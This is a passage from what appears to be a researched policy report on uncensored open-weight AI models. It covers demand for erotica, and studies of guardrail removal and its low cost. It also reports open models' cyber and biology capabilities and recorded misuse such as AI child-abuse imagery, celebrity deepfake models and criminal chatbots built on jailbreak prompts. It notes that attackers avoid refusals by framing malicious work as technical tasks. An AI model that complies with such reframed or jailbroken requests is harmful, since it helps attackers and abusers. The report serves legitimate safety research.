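Filtering alone does not seem to be enough to make a model unpopular. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content from the training data for Wan, its family of video models. But Wan accounted for 62 percent of search results for sexual versions of ten leading video models on Civitai and a related archive, compared with 41 percent for non-sexual versions. Alibaba gave few details of its filter, which may have removed too little. Users may also have restored what it removed, as Mostaque had suggested they could.

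In July 2025 Stability AI went further and barred people from using its models to make sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Civitai would withdraw Stability AI's core models from its own image generator. Stability AI could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had said "We can't take that back" about the older version in the 2023 article that Fortune published.

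### Replika

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role-play worldwide. Its chatbots began answering sexual messages by suggesting a change of subject. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company did not yet see how to make an unfiltered chatbot safe for everyone, according to The Decoder. Users replied with screenshots of advertisements that had promised erotic chat.

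The reaction was severe enough that forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man who had "married" his chatbot in the app before it began to rebuff him.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the change and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. They separately surveyed 101 users, who reported feeling closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. These users came from Reddit forums devoted to the app, so they were probably more attached than most.

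The study measured distress, which is a poor indicator of whether users moved to other services. Someone who misses a particular companion may not accept a different one as a substitute, however explicit it can be. Some users had also bought lifetime subscriptions for $299.99, which could have kept them from leaving.

The ban was also short. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let people who had joined before 1 February switch back to the earlier version. Running a convincing chatbot at home was still difficult for most of the ban, because llama.cpp didn't appear until March.

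The cut-off date allows a better test of displacement than forum posts do. People who joined in late January and early February presumably wanted similar things, but only the January group got erotic role-play back. If a larger share of the February group later took up open models, that would be good evidence of displacement.

### Civitai and the card companies

Companies that want to allow adult content still need a payment processor. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, the share of images that were sexual rose from 56 percent in October 2023 to 73 percent in April 2024, according to earlier research cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* that the site would stop taking card payments on 23 May 2025. Users could no longer buy new memberships or the site currency they spent on generating images.

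That month Civitai also banned models that imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws. Users reposted more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

The number of reposted models is the most direct measure of displacement in any of these cases, but it counts files rather than people. Without the total number of models that Civitai removed, we also can't calculate what proportion survived. And many of the models were for making non-consensual sexual images, so what happened to them is weak evidence of what people who want lawful erotica would do.

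Lawful pornography mostly stayed on Civitai's original site after Civitai lost card payments. The company kept that site as its "freedom-first platform" and opened a second, Civitai Green, which offers non-sexual content and takes cards. The loss therefore had more effect on how people paid than on what they could make.

Tensor.Art, a similar site, went further in July 2025 and temporarily restricted pornographic models and posts, also under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that people who made such models were running out of easy places to host them. People who already had the models on their own computers could keep using them.

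### Age checks on pornography sites

The best measurements of displacement come from US laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law six to three in June 2025, which suggests that such laws will last, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

In Brown and colleagues' browsing data, most restricted viewing continued through virtual private networks (VPNs), and only about a fifth moved to sites that ignored the law. These figures mostly measure the effect of a block, because Pornhub's owner, Aylo, blocked whole states instead of checking users' ages, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026).

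An AI service that offered erotica to verified adults would give people another choice. Some would accept the age check, but the American data can't show how many.

VPNs remain an easy way around age checks. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites under European rules and found only one that appeared to detect VPNs. Even that site let in connections from the cloud servers that some VPNs use. Two others checked ages regardless of the visitor's apparent location.

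Companies already used VPNs to connect staff to their internal systems when the laws gave many people who wanted pornography a new reason to use them. A ban could similarly bring many users to programs that run models at home, even if those programs would have been developed without it.

The comparison is imperfect because pornography viewers can easily return to the same website with a VPN, while a chatbot refuses requests from every country. Getting past a refusal can take repeated attempts, and users may lose their accounts for trying. Displaced role-players may therefore be more likely than pornography viewers to change suppliers.

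Stricter enforcement can also burden people uninvolved in the original dispute. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that legislators may be tempted to ban VPNs, block anonymous browsing or restrict open-source software to make age checks effective. A proposed California law would apply to every operating system, including Linux, which is open source. Trying to make AI companies' bans effective could similarly lead to limits on llama.cpp or Hugging Face, which people mostly use for other purposes.

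### Adult modes at OpenAI and xAI

When people criticized OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for verified adults in October 2025, Sam Altman replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). According to TechSpot, the adult mode was due in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI shelved it in March.

heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, citing the Financial Times, attributes the decision to criticism from investors and resistance among staff, who thought the risk too great for a feature that would add little to the business. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* mentions fears that users would become unhealthily attached and that minors would see sexual content. In August OpenAI began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a version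 of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Better age detection could eventually make an adult mode easier to offer.

ChatGPT's adult mode never launched, so we can't tell from it whether a lawful outlet reduces demand for uncensored models. Production of those models rose sharply from November 2025, soon after Altman's announcement, but the automated program for removing guardrails appeared at the same time. The rise doesn't suggest that people were losing interest in open models while they waited for ChatGPT.

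xAI did open such an outlet. It introduced sexualized companions in its Grok app in July 2025 and soon afterwards a "Spicy" mode for generating images and video. Kamachee and colleagues searched six Reddit forums that November for discussion of video models. Grok accounted for 12.7 percent of results in the sexual forums, a substantial share for a new commercial product. It was still more prominent in the non-sexual forums, while Wan and Stable Video Diffusion, both open-weight, were more prominent in the sexual ones. Because the search covered a single period, it cannot show whether Grok's users had given up an open model.

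In late December 2025, people used Grok's image-editing feature to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, at a peak of 7,751 sexualized images an hour. In January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, then announced it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

The available evidence does not show that demand for open models fell while Grok was at its most permissive. On OpenRouter, open models' share of role-play nearly doubled between May and late 2025, whereas it should have fallen if lawful outlets draw people away from open models. But OpenRouter's customers may have little in common with people who use Grok's app, and attractive new open models were released in those months. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that open models still dominated sexual fakes on one forum, but many people there want content that a lawful service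 would refuse. Neither finding rules out a smaller effect among ordinary role-players.

### Would a lawful outlet starve the uncensored ecosystem?

The argument for permissive mainstream services is that if ChatGPT wrote erotica for adults, most people who wanted it would have no reason to install an uncensored open model. The hobbyists who build these models would lose testers, donors and some of their own motivation, and people with dangerous aims would have fewer new tools to use.

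AI Dungeon's case suggests that when a convenient permissive service exists, many people will choose it over running a model themselves. NovelAI attracted thousands of people with a service they could use in a browser, while running KoboldAI at home required a suitable graphics card. But NovelAI was built on an open model, so its customers still gave the company a reason to improve one, even if it kept some of the results private.

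Lawful outlets have also existed throughout the growth of uncensored models. NovelAI, Candy.ai and others sell sexual fiction or companionship. A supporter could reply that none of them has ChatGPT's quality or reach, and that ChatGPT's subscribers would get erotica at no extra cost. In 2023, by comparison, Replika charged $19.99 a month for a subscription that included erotic role-play. However, someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for electricity to run an uncensored model, and the savings grow with long role-plays. A mainstream service would appeal most to occasional users, who probably build the fewest tools.

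Privacy is a harder problem for the argument. AI Dungeon never banned erotica about adults, but users who wrote it were angry that staff could read their stories. Latitude now encrypts stories and no longer has people review unpublished ones, so a service can take steps to regain trust. But an adult mode like OpenAI's would also ask users to verify their age with the company that processes their fantasies, while people who run a model on their own laptop don't have to verify their age or share their fantasies with a company.

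Users also cannot rely on a permissive service to stay permissive. A regulator prompted Replika's ban, a supplier forced Latitude to add its filter, card companies pressured Civitai and Tensor.Art, and investors helped end OpenAI's plan. Someone who has lost a companion or a collection of stories in this way has good reason to keep a copy of a model at home, even when a company offers the same thing online. A lawful outlet could draw such people away only if they believed it would last.

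No lawful service will meet some of the demand. Latitude was right to block sexual stories about children, and no reputable company would restore the Civitai models that people used to make fake pornography of real women. If everyone else left for mainstream services, the people who want this material would make up more of the remaining demand for uncensored models. They would also have less money and labour to draw on, but that matters only if the tools they want are expensive. By 2023, the computing for an uncensored version of a small model cost only a few hundred dollars.

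For that reason, a lawful outlet would probably have had more effect in 2021, when KoboldAI was new and few people could run a language model at home, than today. An outlet today might still reduce the number of volunteers who prepare and distribute new models. Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on some models reduce harm even when other models lack them, because the extra effort deters some people. By the same reasoning, drawing casual users away from uncensored models could be worthwhile even if determined users stayed.

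Any such benefit has to outweigh the harm done by the mainstream product. Grok gave image editing to people who would never have installed an open model, and some of them used it to abuse others. An outlet limited to written fiction about adults would avoid that harm, though not the attachment that De Freitas and colleagues documented. Such an outlet would also be easier to correct than an open model. Italy's regulator got Replika to change within weeks, and xAI could restrict Grok for everyone at once, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 remains on computers that neither a regulator nor its developer can reach.

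## Tests of how dangerous modified models are

The danger from altered models that stay on people's computers depends on how much they can help someone who wants to cause harm. Removing guardrails makes a model more likely to answer dangerous requests but doesn't improve its answers.

An example with invented figures shows how willingness and quality combine. A small altered model answers 80 percent of dangerous requests, but only 5 percent of its answers are good enough to use. It therefore helps with

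0.80 × 0.05 = 4 percent

of requests. A much larger model with its guardrails intact answers only 20 percent, but half of its answers are usable, so it helps with 10 percent. If someone removes the larger model's guardrails without making its answers worse, the figure rises to 40 percent. Guardrail removal matters most for models that already know a lot.

### How often modified models comply

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj picked 20 modified models from the 8,608 repositories in the sample and gave them 50 unsafe prompts on subjects such as crime, election disinformation and evading regulation. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 percent for five unmodified models. For harmful instructions, a category that includes fraud, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent. GPT-5 sorted the responses, and its judgements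 of whether a response complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7 percent of the 300 cases checked.

Model size made little difference to compliance. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion, and the second most compliant model was a version compressed to 5 bits per weight. So a model that fits on a home computer can refuse as rarely as one that needs a server.

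The most compliant model tested was a merge, and it refused less often than a component model that was also tested. Merging, which anime fans and role-players helped to popularize, may have made it more permissive, but its other components could have been more permissive to begin with.

The modified models came from many families but the study tested only five originals, so the gap between 80.0 and 19.2 percent is not a strict before-and-after comparison. One of the five originals, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39 percent of requests, so the other four averaged about 14 percent. The selection also favoured large and recent models, so the typical download may behave differently. Some prompts tested Chinese rules, on matters such as social stability, that a model can break without helping anyone commit a violent crime.

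The study's main limitation is that it scored whether a model complied, not whether its answer was correct, so a fraud plan that wouldn't work counted the same as one that would.

### What removal costs in general ability

Changing a model's weights to stop it from refusing requests can damage its other abilities. In Sokhansanj's test, 0.6 percent of the modified models' responses were errors and 2.6 percent were nonsense, while the unmodified models produced neither.

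An altered version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, with about 216,000 downloads, allows a more direct comparison with the original. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body.

| Test | Original | Altered | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 84.4% | 83.8% | −0.7 |
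| MMLU, science and engineering | 84.6% | 84.0% | −0.6 |
| TruthfulQA, first scoring method | 40.3% | 34.5% | −5.8 |
| TruthfulQA, second scoring method | 58.3% | 51.4% | −6.9 |

The drop in general knowledge is small enough to be noise. The drop on TruthfulQA is larger, perhaps because a model altered to comply with more requests also affirms more common misconceptions. That would make it a worse guide for a novice, who is less likely than an expert to notice an error stated confidently.

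Multiple-choice tests may also miss damage that matters in long tasks. If the chance of completing each step fell from 99 to 98 percent, the chance of completing 32 steps in a row would fall from 72 to 52 percent. The test results suggest that removing guardrails leaves most of a model's knowledge intact, but they are weak evidence of how well an altered model would carry out a long attack.

### How far open models trail closed ones

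An altered model is unlikely to be much more capable than the model it came from, so the best open-weight releases set a rough upper limit on what altered models can do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

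Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general lag at about four months using an index from Epoch AI, and at 4.4 months using the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long.

Two government bodies have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Epoch AI published another estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on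 cyber*, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarized in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American model | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | General ability, average gap | Several | about 4 months |
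| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the differences come from the choice of dates. AISI and CAISI compared release dates. Barry compared the best open model available in October with closed models from six or seven months earlier, although GLM-5.3 had come out in August. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

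The cyber lag has shortened since 2025, when AISI measured it at six to ten months. Defenders who can use the best closed models therefore have less time to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without enforceable safeguards.

These estimates describe models far larger than most uncensored ones, which must be considerably further behind.

### Open models in cyber tests

In July 2026 Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still well below the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, tested it on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, in any of its 41 attempts, while the most capable closed models achieved it in 20 of the 41 on average.

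The same assessment included a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this result applies best to small, poorly defended systems.

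Later open models did better. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used about $1,000 of computing to turn published security fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser before users had received the updates. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, also found that the model could build complete attacks by itself. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's separate result makes their finding about capability easier to believe.

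In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new Kimi model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that open models' lag behind closed ones had broadly held, while the cyber capability of models anyone can download had increased.

None of this required a modified model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing an attack, it never refused. Kimi K3's guardrails did not stop it from attempting such work either. Removing these models' guardrails would add little for an attacker who can describe the work as a technical task.

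Such an attacker also has little need for the tools that make models run on laptops. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, using an 8-bit version that Z.ai itself appears to use. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at Z.ai's advertised prices, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched most closely. An attempt with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. Quantization by hobbyists may matter more to someone who wants to avoid rented computers, but that person would have to accept a much weaker model or buy expensive hardware.

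For this kind of misuse, then, the danger comes mostly from the base model, which a large company trained for its own reasons. Demand for role-play could make smaller models more useful to attackers, but these tests didn't include any. CAISI also says it tested no versions with their guardrails removed. To measure the effect of removal, researchers would need to run the original and altered versions of a model on the same tasks and compare their success rates.

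### Biology and the laboratory trial

Removing guardrails probably makes more difference in biology, where the original models refuse more. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models it tested, but more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks.

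Answering questions on a screen is still very different from working in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them access to a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

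The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Four people (5.2 percent) in the AI group did so, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group did have some advantages. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days earlier on average. In the later tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight disadvantage) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

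So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Models at the time often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. Someone with scientific training might have gained more from the same models.

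The result does not apply to the models of late 2026. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, scores as well on general ability as a closed model from September 2026, more than a year after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was in one way easier than a real attempt, because it supplied the materials and a working laboratory.

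Hong and colleagues had the companies' safety filters switched off for the trial, but they did not test uncensored models, meaning versions with the trained refusals removed. The trial still shows that high scores on biology questions can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab.

### Can a model allow sex but lack dangerous knowledge?

If developers could leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, removing its refusals to write erotica would not make it very useful to someone planning a biological attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can leave such knowledge out. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats.

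The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all of these, about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous facts. They first discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the full test. On a version that did not show the possible answers together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

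The knowledge missing from the filtered models was also hard to restore. When O'Brien and colleagues trained these models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text, over 10,000 steps, the filtering remained far more effective than other safeguards. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

That training took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $68 at $2 per processor hour, so computing power is not the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle is getting good training material. The stand-in dataset and its questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. By comparison, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that one team removed most of the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

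When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the models still lacked the biology knowledge, while a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working. Fine-tuning for role-play on romantic fiction should have a similar effect, although they didn't test it. If so, a hobbyist could make a filtered model more permissive about sex without accidentally teaching it the biology.

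Filtering works less well on a model's general tendencies than on specific knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. If they are right, developers could remove the relevant virology from the training data and leave sexual material in. Users who want erotica would then have little reason to object. In contrast, many Stable Diffusion users stayed with the old version after Stability AI removed sexual images from the new one's training data.

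The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied documents. Someone who already has the right documents may need less help from a model, though a novice might still want it to explain them. The models were also small and not trained as chatbots, and they were tested mostly with multiple-choice questions.

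Later work suggests that filtering could be more effective in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more as the models grew. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody had yet established whether this also applied to specialized biology models. Developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already excluded data on many viruses.

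*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that suppresses a subject, using medical knowledge as the test case. Restoring that knowledge to a billion-parameter model took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If the same holds for dangerous subjects in large models, the shortage of good training material would become a much greater obstacle.

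Removing hazardous knowledge from a model can also hinder legitimate research. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that facts that make biological threats easier to create also help people develop vaccines. It proposes marking hazardous sentences during training so that the model keeps the knowledge but learns more precisely what to refuse. This may suit a company that controls access to its model, but it offers less protection for an open-weight model, because a user who removes the refusals would probably get the knowledge too.

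Filtering can protect only new releases, not the capable unfiltered models people already have. Cyber capability would also be much harder to filter out than virology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and programming is one of the main uses of these models.

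## Recorded misuse of uncensored models

Tests show what a modified model could do for an offender, but not whether offenders use one. Hotlines, police, AI companies and researchers who study criminal markets have recorded two kinds of misuse. Some people make sexual images of children, or of real adults who have not consented, so the sexual demand leads directly to the harm. Others want to defraud or hack someone, and the claim is that they benefit from tools that exist partly because of demand for lawful erotica.

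### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organization that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. In the first half of 2026 it assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a figure of 4,586 for all of 2025, so the half-year count is already 38 percent higher. The 2025 images made up about 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded that year. If the rest of its caseload has stayed about the same, AI images still make up less than 3 percent of the total.

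Videos have increased much faster. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025 and only 13 in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Images and videos together came to 8,029 in 2025, a rise of 14 percent. The 2024 total must therefore have been about

8,029 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 7,043

and nearly all of it was still images. The number of still images seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025, while videos multiplied, before rising sharply in 2026. The long-term trend is upward, but a single year's change in one format can be misleading.

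The IWF also found that AI-generated material was in the most severe legal category more often than other illegal material. In 2025, 65 percent of AI videos were in this category, compared with 43 percent of other illegal videos. For images, the figures were 23 percent and 15 percent.

These figures are counts of files, not of offenders or victims. The IWF notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child, so a few prolific people could account for much of a year's increase. Its analysts can count only the files they find or that others report to them.

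Fake sexual images of children harm real children, because offenders make them from photographs of past victims or of children they know. In the first six months of 2026, British children sent a removal service 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software.

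The National Crime Agency told the IWF that British police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse of all kinds. The figure does not show how many of them used AI.

It is also uncertain how much of the material comes from open-weight models, since some could come from commercial services whose safeguards failed. Still, offenders have obvious reasons to prefer a model they can alter in private, and the IWF quotes one who was surprised at "just how uncensored" the technology was.

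Text can be abusive too. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes chatbot services on the open web that encourage users to act out the abuse of children. Lin and colleagues examined a role-play site that ran on uncensored open models and had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom presumably wanted lawful fiction about adults. The site banned scenarios about child abuse and began to delete them, but some users disguised theirs. Lawful and unlawful demand can therefore support the same business, and the company may struggle to separate them even when it tries.

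### Models made to depict real people

The best count of tools for making fake images of real people comes from *Deepfakes on Demand*, a paper by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. They searched a large model-sharing site for image-model variants whose makers had labelled them as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Users uploaded almost 2,400 new ones in the final month of that period.

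The researchers then examined a separate sample from two sites by hand. Of the 2,083 variants in it that depicted real people, 96 percent depicted women. Some of the "celebrities" on the first site were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 social media followers.

Not all these variants were for sexual images. About 15 percent carried the tag "sexy", and well under 1 percent carried an explicit tag. But the site banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had good reason to leave such tags out. Download counts also don't show how many images people made with the variants.

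The site let users tip uploaders, and tips for all of these variants came to roughly $1,500, or about four cents per variant. Some uploaders may have earned more through private commissions, but most evidently did not need much payment. A small group uploaded a large share of the variants. About half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one each, while one person shared 975. Cutting off the money would probably not stop people who make these variants for so little, but removing the most active accounts might do more.

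These images, such as fake sexual pictures of classmates, are the clearest harm connected with restricted uses and modified open models. They don't quite match the claim, which is about hackers or terrorists benefiting from other people's demand for erotica. There is still spillover if hobbyists who want lawful pornography improve a general image model and someone else then uses it for abuse. The counts of images and variants can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because they don't record who developed the underlying tools or why.

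### Tracing uncensored models to criminal services

Researchers have to identify uncensored language models before they can find out whether these models help other kinds of crime. Lin and colleagues could not install and question every model on Hugging Face, and many model pages lack information about whether guardrails are missing, so they traced how the models were related to one another.

The researchers collected 1,309 datasets and 17,104 models that might be uncensored or related to uncensored models. They then drew these as a network, with arrows from each parent to anything made from it by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or copying. For example, a model with an uninformative page might have an uncensored parent and a training dataset full of harmful answers, both of which would suggest that the model was uncensored.

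A program learned how much weight to give each relationship. It converted the text of every page into a long list of numbers, and then calculated a new list for each point from its neighbours:

h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ is the list for a neighbour u, W is a grid of numbers that the program learns, and αᵥᵤ is the weight it gives that neighbour. The weights add up to 1. In a much simplified version with invented figures, each page has a single score from 0 (guardrails intact) to 1 (uncensored). If the parent scores 0.9 and has a weight of 0.6, and the dataset scores 0.8 and has a weight of 0.4, the new model scores

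0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86

and the program would label it uncensored.

Lin and colleagues trained the program on 2,436 models whose status they already knew, half of them uncensored. It correctly classified 98.9 percent of examples held back from training, compared with 74 percent for a simple keyword search. They ran it on the whole collection to identify the 11,598 uncensored models in their count. It may be less accurate on that larger group, because the known examples came from pages that stated the model's status, and the program is most needed for models whose pages don't.

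The same study also tested 84 of the uncensored models directly. The models answered 89 percent of requests about malware but only 40 percent of requests for adult content, which is surprising if erotica is the main reason such models exist. But the test used only five prompts per subject and counted any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as compliance.

The evidence linking uncensored models to crime is weaker. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and storytelling as malicious services, though much of it may be lawful fiction about adults. Of the 52 websites they found running on uncensored models, only ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of these ten may also be lawful, since at least one belongs to a company that markets its models to security professionals. None of the 229 public code projects they examined was specifically for hacking.

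Developers also tended to choose specialized models. In 85 percent of the services that Lin and colleagues called malicious, the model's advertised purpose matched the service's. Role-play sites mostly used role-play models, such as MythoMax, while hacking sites could use models that security companies had trained and published. This is evidence that role-play models themselves do little to help hackers, though hackers may still benefit from shared methods of merging and compressing models.

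Underground forums provide more direct evidence of criminal interest. Lin and colleagues searched three of them for the names of uncensored models and collected 16,106 listings, of which 32 remained after they filtered out irrelevant matches. Twenty of these advertised applications, including some for sexual role-play. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to run an uncensored model at home instead of paying for a criminal chatbot.

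One of these guides recommended four models, all of which appear to be general uncensored models. At least two were in a file format that volunteers commonly use for quantized copies. This is the clearest sign of spillover in the study, because someone who wanted malicious code could use files that volunteers had prepared for anyone with a home computer. But quantization had plenty of support from people with no interest in role-play, so the guide's author would probably have had similar files without demand from role-players.

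### Early criminal chatbots relied mostly on closed models

Two years earlier, many sellers of criminal chatbots did not use open models. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) drew on evidence from nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 14 services that offered to write malicious code and, in many cases, phishing emails or scam websites. They obtained nine of these, seven by paying and two as free samples, and looked for clues to the model behind each.

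| What the service relied on | Number of services |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI model, confirmed from code, network traffic or a hosting page | 4 |
| Probably an OpenAI model, judging by the service's own description or its traffic | 2 |
| Prompts for getting a public model past its refusals | 2 |
| Probably an uncensored open-weight model | 1 |

The study classes five of the nine services as "uncensored", but that label can mislead because three of the five used or claimed to use older OpenAI models, which ran on OpenAI's servers and which nobody could download. Those three stopped working when OpenAI retired the models in January 2024.

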